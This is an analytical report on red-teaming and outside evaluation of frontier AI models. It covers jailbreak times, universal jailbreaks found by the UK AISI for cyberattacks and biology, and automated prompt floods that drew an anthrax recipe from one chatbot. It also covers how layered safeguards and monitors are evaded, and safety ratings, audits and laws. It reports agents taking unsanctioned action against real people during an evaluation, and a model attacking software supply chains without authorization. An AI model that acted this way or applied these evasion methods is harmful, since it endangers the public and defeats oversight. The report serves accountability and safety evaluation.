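The time needed to jailbreak a single model varies greatly with the type of request. Davies reports that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI also found that a model answered some requests without any jailbreak, on subjects that the developer's safeguards were meant to cover.

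| System | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| Davies's example | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyberattacks | About 6 hours |
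| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours |

Cyberattacks are harder to safeguard against than biological weapons, so the six hours for GPT-5.5 do not mean that safeguards had got worse since 2025. Testers may also have had different access in the two cases. Davies calls time a rough metric and says his team is working on better ones.

AISI says a novice would take far longer than these experts. But a novice could copy someone else's method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in attacks.

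AISI found that the forbidden information it obtained with universal jailbreaks was nearly as accurate as information from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But its headline comparison is based on how often the model complied, and AISI warns that this does not show whether the answers were accurate or a novice could use them.

### Cyber safeguards in 2026

AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks in spring 2026. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious requests, and AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on all of them, including tasks where the model acted as an agent over many turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

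OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how well the final version worked, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that it repaired the safeguards after independent testing found that they failed.

AISI also found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before its release on 9 July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It often developed them within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and appeared not to lower its scores on public tests of offensive cyber skill. In this respect they were more worrying than the disguises that had sharply lowered Claude Opus 4's science scores.

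OpenAI had designed its safeguards largely to prevent universal jailbreaks, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of turns and an attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each one. OpenAI's other defences, such as closing suspicious accounts, might still catch the attacker.

Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, but OpenAI released the model and promised more testing. OpenAI argues that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that the aim is to make them take considerable time and effort to find. By that standard, finding one within hours is a poor result, though AISI could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions as it worked, which would have made the search much quicker.

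OpenAI's own tests gave better results. The company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, then measured what share of a standard set of cybersecurity tasks an attacker could complete with the best jailbreak. With the safeguards blocking harmful requests, the attacker could complete 10% of the tasks at first and 0% after repairs. With blocking switched off, the figure was 83%. The 0% result applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about, while AISI kept finding new ones.

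GPT-5.6's monitoring system also did worse on cyberattacks than on biology in OpenAI's tests. It caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the cyber ones. OpenAI chose difficult examples, so the figures do not represent ordinary traffic, but the gap fits AISI's experience that developers protect biology best.

AISI also automates some of its attacks, including the technique it announced in February 2026 for breaking the best-defended systems. In May, a New York Times reporter watched the team ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, the testers sent it thousands of computer-generated prompts until it produced a detailed recipe. The newspaper withheld the chatbot's name for safety reasons.

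### Does capability or investment explain resistance?

Davies's claim that resistance depends mainly on investment in safeguards rests on two kinds of evidence. The better known is the weak correlation between capability and resistance, about 0.31 (R² = 0.097) on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The UK AI Security Institute measured capability with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and resistance with attacks selected from Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition.

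The Institute did not say how many models it included, which makes the result hard to interpret. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.31 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.15 to 0.66. Capability could then still be a fairly important explanation, but not a near-complete one. Models from the same developer also share training methods, so they are not independent examples. Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability.

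The competition tested agents, often with hostile instructions in outside material. A model might be bad at spotting those instructions and still refuse to discuss pathogens. The comparison also did not measure how much the companies spent on safeguards. A weak link with capability is consistent with investment being the explanation, but does not show that it is.

The differences within a single model are better evidence. Davies's team needed five hours for biology and ten minutes for other subjects on the same model, so it is hard to see how general capability could explain the gap. Something specific to biology must have made the difference, and developers had added classifiers and training for that subject. Part of the gap may also exist because biological weapons have few legitimate uses, so a developer can block requests about them with less harm to ordinary users.

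Greater capability can even help an attacker, if the main model comes to understand disguised messages that a weaker monitor cannot.

If Davies is right, companies can improve their safeguards when they choose to, but users cannot assume that the next model will be safer because it is more intelligent. Davies's claim also fits the uneven results for different developers, but it is based mostly on models from 2025 or earlier. Later models may be better at using their own reasoning to recognise an attack.

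### The newest models

Outsiders have published less about jailbreaks of the models released since September 2026. OpenAI says internal and external testers attacked GPT-6 Astra, and that it checked the model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. The refusal rates given earlier come from OpenAI's own tests, and Gray Swan's outside test covered prompt injection.

AISI reported in a September post on Astra that, in simulations, the model attacked the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs depend on) without authorization more often than OpenAI's previous models did. This is evidence about what Astra does without being told to, and a model could behave badly in this way while resisting hostile users well.

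Anthropic reported AISI's tests of Claude Opus 5 on simulated computer networks, which measured the model's skill at cyberattacks, not the strength of its safeguards. As of 23 November, AISI's red team had listed no posts about jailbreaks of Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4. AISI may still have tested all three, since it shares much of its research only with companies and parts of the government.

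In October, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and removed fairly specific knowledge, but it might not survive fine-tuning. This is a more cautious conclusion than earlier findings that filtered language models resist fine-tuning well, though protein models work differently and the results may not carry over.

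### Private testers and rivals

Private testers can get nearly as much access as governments. Four private red-teaming organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June, about five weeks before its release. OpenAI gave them a special connection to the system that showed the safety monitor's chain of thought and the classifiers' decisions. They searched for universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and biology, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. However, it said only that it had worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI found.

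Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, also tests models before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that one of them, they don't say which, did research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. The attacks combined simple techniques that were already public. Combining them makes sense against layered safeguards because one technique can disguise the question and another the answer.

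The number of jailbreaks may overstate the number of separate weaknesses, since ten techniques can be paired in 45 ways and many of the pairs may exploit the same weakness. The difference between the models is more informative. Two of the four were still vulnerable to publicly available methods, which agrees with AISI's finding that some developers protect their models much better than others. The other two may still be vulnerable to new attacks that AISI's experts invent, even if they resisted simple ones.

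In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models and published the results. 3L3C's *OpenAI + Anthropic Safety Tests*, a commentary for security teams, welcomed this as a move towards trust based on measurement.

A rival has skilled attackers and no reason to hide the other company's weaknesses. But OpenAI was comparing Claude with its own products, which mostly did better on the jailbreak tests. OpenAI did correct a grading error that had made o3 look better, which makes the rest of its account more credible. Each company also knew that the other would publish results about its models, and this may have discouraged harsh conclusions. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the exercise is more useful as a precedent than as a guide to current products.

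### How much a test can prove

A successful jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, but not that a criminal would find it. AISI's testers could see why their attacks failed and did not lose their accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them these advantages to find weaknesses quickly. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need more hours than AISI reports, but nobody has measured how many more.

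Failing to find a jailbreak proves much less than finding one, especially after a short search. Suppose an observer who knows AISI's record is 95% sure that a new system has a universal jailbreak, and that a team would need 100 hours on average to find it. If such discoveries come at random, a team that searches for 40 hours would miss an existing jailbreak 67% of the time, so after an unsuccessful search the observer should still be about 93% sure that there is one. After 400 hours without success, the observer should be only about 26% sure. A long test that finds nothing can therefore be quite reassuring, but only about attackers no better than the testers.

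Pre-release tests are usually short compared with the months attackers have afterwards. OpenAI's private testers had about five weeks with GPT-5.6. A developer may also still be changing the safeguards during testing, so the released version can differ from every version the testers attacked, as happened with GPT-5.5.

Because access is voluntary, a company that expects to do badly can decline, delay or offer a narrower test, so the systems AISI examines closely may be better protected than the rest of the market. AISI's researchers also receive no information about how developers train their leading models, so they can show that a safeguard fails but may have to leave the developer to work out why.

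AISI has good reason to withhold its methods, but it often withholds the models' names too. Leaving out the names probably makes companies more willing to cooperate. It also means that a hospital or bank choosing between two AI systems can't find out which one took 30 minutes to break and which took five hours.

Giving outside testers deep access also carries risks. In 2026 AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published changes to its security and said more work remained. AISI's most informative tests depend on access to powerful models with their safeguards removed, and a developer might reasonably hesitate to give such a model to a tester that cannot contain it.

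## Who checks the programmes themselves?

A test of one model shows little about how its developer decides what to test, which outsiders to let in or what to do about a bad result. Raters compare developers on these points using mostly public evidence. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to hire auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company.

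### How the AI Safety Index works

One such rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition, the fourth, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute hopes that making companies' practices easy to compare will create reputational pressure to counteract the commercial pressure to cut corners.

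Its staff gathered evidence until 3 June from system cards, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. xAI, the developer of Grok, answered the previous survey but not this one.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK AI Security Institute. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The staff averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ means the experts agreed or some gave a B and others a C-.

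The letter grades also make small differences look larger. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, and would have received a B- with 2.7. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C. Google DeepMind also got a C, with 2.01.

The overall grade is a poor guide to safeguards because it averages all six areas. Anthropic's average fell considerably because of its D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. If each letter counts at its standard grade-point value, its grades in the other five areas average 2.8. The grades also make it hard to tell what the experts thought of Constitutional Classifiers, because the index counts the classifiers as a constructive attempt at existential safety, an area where the panel judged the companies' efforts "entirely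 inadequate".

### What the risk-assessment grades measure

Risk assessment is the area closest to red-teaming. Three of its six indicators cover the company's own tests: whether it looks for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to bring them out, and whether it runs trials to measure how much a model helps people do harm. The other three cover whether outsiders review those tests, can test the model before release, and can earn a bounty for reporting flaws.

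None of these indicators directly measures how well a model's safeguards resist attack. The index includes some benchmark results on this, but they count towards the grade for current harms, along with matters such as privacy, past incidents and military use. The table shows both grades and two of the benchmarks. HarmBench tests resistance to jailbreaks, and a higher score is better. The agent test measures vulnerability to malicious users and prompt injection, and a lower score is better.

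| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | HarmBench (out of 1) | Agent test (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 0.99 | 41.5 |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 0.94 | 44.5 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 0.87 | 68.0 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | no result | no result |
| xAI | D- | F | 0.91 | 90.1 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | 0.80 | 75.8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | 0.99 | no result |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | 0.68 | 90.9 |
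| Mistral | F | F | 0.47 | 90.9 |

Alibaba's model matched OpenAI's on HarmBench, yet Alibaba got an F for risk assessment because it published almost nothing about testing for dangerous capabilities. The grade is reasonable for risk assessment, since a company that does not look for dangers can't know which requests its model ought to refuse, but it does not measure jailbreak resistance. xAI's model did well on HarmBench and very badly on the agent test, so even the benchmarks give different impressions of the same model.

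A third benchmark uses expert-level virology questions that specialists think a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3%. The Future of Life Institute calls this a refusal rate but treats lower scores as better, so the figures are presumably the share of questions the models answered. If so, GPT-5.5 answered most of these questions even though it resisted almost every attack on HarmBench. A fixed set of openly harmful requests would not reveal that weakness.

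### What the survey revealed about outside testing

The companies' answers about the terms of outside testing are more useful than the grades. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI said outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the company had begun using it widely internally. Meta's outside testers, including a firm hired to check jailbreak resistance, finished before wide internal use began.

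The timing of testing matters because a model can do harm before its public release, for instance if an employee misuses it or it reads a hostile web page while working on the company's code. Testers who come in after this period can still protect the public, but their findings come too late to prevent earlier harm.

The survey also shows how much control developers keep over what the public learns. Testers who work with OpenAI before a release need its approval to publish their results, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes into the system card. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of what the testers found. Anthropic lets evaluators publish, but only after it has reviewed their findings and possibly removed parts. A company that can remove a working jailbreak from a report could also remove an embarrassing failure rate, and readers could not tell which it had removed.

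OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and Google DeepMind also pays its testers. Both companies say that payment never depends on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to please the developer. A private firm may still avoid being too harsh because it hopes to be hired to test the next model. This is less of a concern with the British and American government institutes, and OpenAI reported no financial ties to either.

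The evidence sheet is blank for all nine companies on whether outside experts had checked each company's own safety tests. Such a check assesses whether the company's attackers were skilled enough, whether its harmful requests were realistic and whether the results support its conclusions, whereas testing the model means trying to break its safeguards. Reviewers credited Anthropic's safety framework with a commitment to outside review, but the index recorded no such review for Claude Opus 4.7.

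### Where the index can go wrong

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume they are true, and that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice. A company that describes its red-teaming in detail can earn credit for it, while one that does the same work without disclosing it may get an F.

The index's summary sometimes does not match its evidence. According to the summary, Meta offers bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but the evidence sheet describes a programme restricted to privacy and security flaws, such as extracting training data. The evidence sheet is more consistent with what Barton-Cooper and Gleave found when they looked for ways to report jailbreaks. Readers may therefore want to check the evidence behind a grade before using it.

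The grades are also old by the standards of this field. The index stopped collecting evidence six days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so the grades do not cover the bypass that Amazon found, the new classifier, or anything OpenAI has released since GPT-5.5. Two editions a year are enough to follow a company's policies, but a developer may release and repair several models between editions.

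Mistral, a French company that the index covered for the first time, came last. It told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he was very disappointed with the result and that his staff had contacted Mistral many times without getting a survey response.

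Mistral has a point about some indicators. One covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which no company that publishes its weights can do reliably. But a developer of open models can still test for dangerous capabilities, invite outsiders to attack a model before release and publish the results. These steps arguably matter more for Mistral than for OpenAI, because Mistral can't withdraw a model after people have downloaded it. The index's bias towards closed models also can't explain Mistral's low HarmBench score, since the test measures how the model itself responds.

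Another concern is that the rater has its own views about AI policy. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both fall under information sharing, so they can affect the overall grade but do not directly affect the risk-assessment grade. The outside panel reduces the institute's influence over the grades, but the institute still chose the experts, the indicators and the evidence.

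It is hard to tell whether the ratings change what companies do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it published a fuller safety framework and expanded its testing, but it may have made those changes for other reasons, including new laws. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and stopped answering the survey.

### What the EU's code asks for

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

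The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed requirements for outside testing. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must run tests that at least match the state of the art. The tests should include some open-ended work, and red-teaming is one suggested method.

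Testers must also try hard enough to bring out what a model can do. They should be as capable as the people who might misuse it, so a company worried about skilled hackers can't rely on testers who only paste in old jailbreaks. Testers might need to give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training.

The code asks companies to use qualified independent evaluators as well, and to give them:

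- access to the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the standing instructions the model receives, relevant training data and earlier test results;
- enough time, computing power and technical support.

A developer needs evaluators' permission to store or analyse what they type during tests. This protects evaluators' methods and makes the results more informative, because a developer that could study the attacks might train its model to resist those in particular.

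A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. The first exemption could leave a large gap for safeguards, since jailbreak resistance can get worse from one version to the next, as it did with GPT-6.2. The second could matter in biology, where few people have both scientific knowledge and experience of attacking models.

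### What American states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar disclosure rules. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, or substantially changes an existing one, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

That rule requires developers to report on outside testing but not to arrange it. A developer that used no outside evaluators could presumably comply by saying so. The rule still has some value, because the admission would be public and a competitor's report might show weeks of outside testing. A false statement would also breach a legal duty, whereas a vague answer to the index's survey would not.

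Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make payment depend on the outcome. Auditors must have access to technical experts and to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the law.

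The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied with its duties, explain the methods used and disclose any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the full report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's attorney general also gets the redacted report.

The audit mainly checks whether the developer has met its obligations under its own safety framework. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to red-team every major model, and another promises 500 hours of attacks by experts who have broken similar systems. If the first spends ten hours and the second spends 400, the first may pass its audit and the second may fail, despite doing far more work. Audits could therefore give companies a reason to make vaguer promises. The index's experts already complain that thresholds in the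 companies' frameworks are rarely quantitative.

Audits would be most useful for finding where a company did not do what it said it would. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for many contractor conversations for almost a year. An auditor with no skill at breaking models might have found the gap by comparing a list of every place Claude runs with a list of where the classifiers run.

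### A different approach in China

China has no binding national rules that specifically cover the assessment of frontier risks such as help with biological weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute. A draft standard from Shanghai would have evaluators analyse both the harmful material a system misses and the harmless material it wrongly flags, which is more than the American disclosure rules explicitly require. The standard would not be binding even if adopted.

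Binding Chinese rules require security assessments before release and specify what models must refuse. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend their services. These rules may help explain why Alibaba's model refused so reliably while the company published so little about catastrophic risks. A regulator may have seen test results that the index's experts did not, so an F for public disclosure does not prove that nobody outside the company has checked.

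### Ratings, audits and embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator could see things that a rater or a yearly auditor would miss, such as a meeting where engineers decide to loosen a classifier because it blocks too many customers, or a difference between the released version and the one that outsiders tested. The value of Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises will depend on the terms, especially which systems evaluators can access, who pays them and whether they can publish without permission.

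| | Rating (AI Safety Index) | Audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Public documents and survey answers | All material reasonably necessary | Potentially daily work and live systems |
| Independence | Companies neither choose nor pay the panel | Developer hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other | Depends on who pays and who can end the arrangement |
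| Expertise | AI researchers and policy experts | Auditing, with access to technical experts | Could include specialists in attacking models |
| Power over the developer | Publicity | Signed public report, also sent to the attorney general | Only what the agreement or a law provides |

The evaluators with the best access are likely to depend most on the company. A rater can publish a failing grade without the company's permission, but has to trust its account of its tests. An embedded evaluator can check that account against the records, but may come to share colleagues' assumptions after months in the same office, or hesitate to criticise a company that can withdraw access. OpenAI and Google DeepMind control what outside testers publish before release, so dependence is a practical problem even for people who stay only a few weeks.

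Companies could reduce the problem by giving embedded evaluators fixed terms, paying them through an independent fund and letting them report to a government body without company approval. They could also publish how many serious weaknesses the evaluators found and how many remained at release.

Neither the index nor the Illinois audit gives an outsider the power to stop a release. A company could give an embedded evaluator that power, but it could presumably take it back, as the leading developers did with their pledges to pause. The index's experts criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release against executives' wishes. An evaluator who found a universal jailbreak the day before a launch would therefore have to persuade the people who want the launch to delay it.
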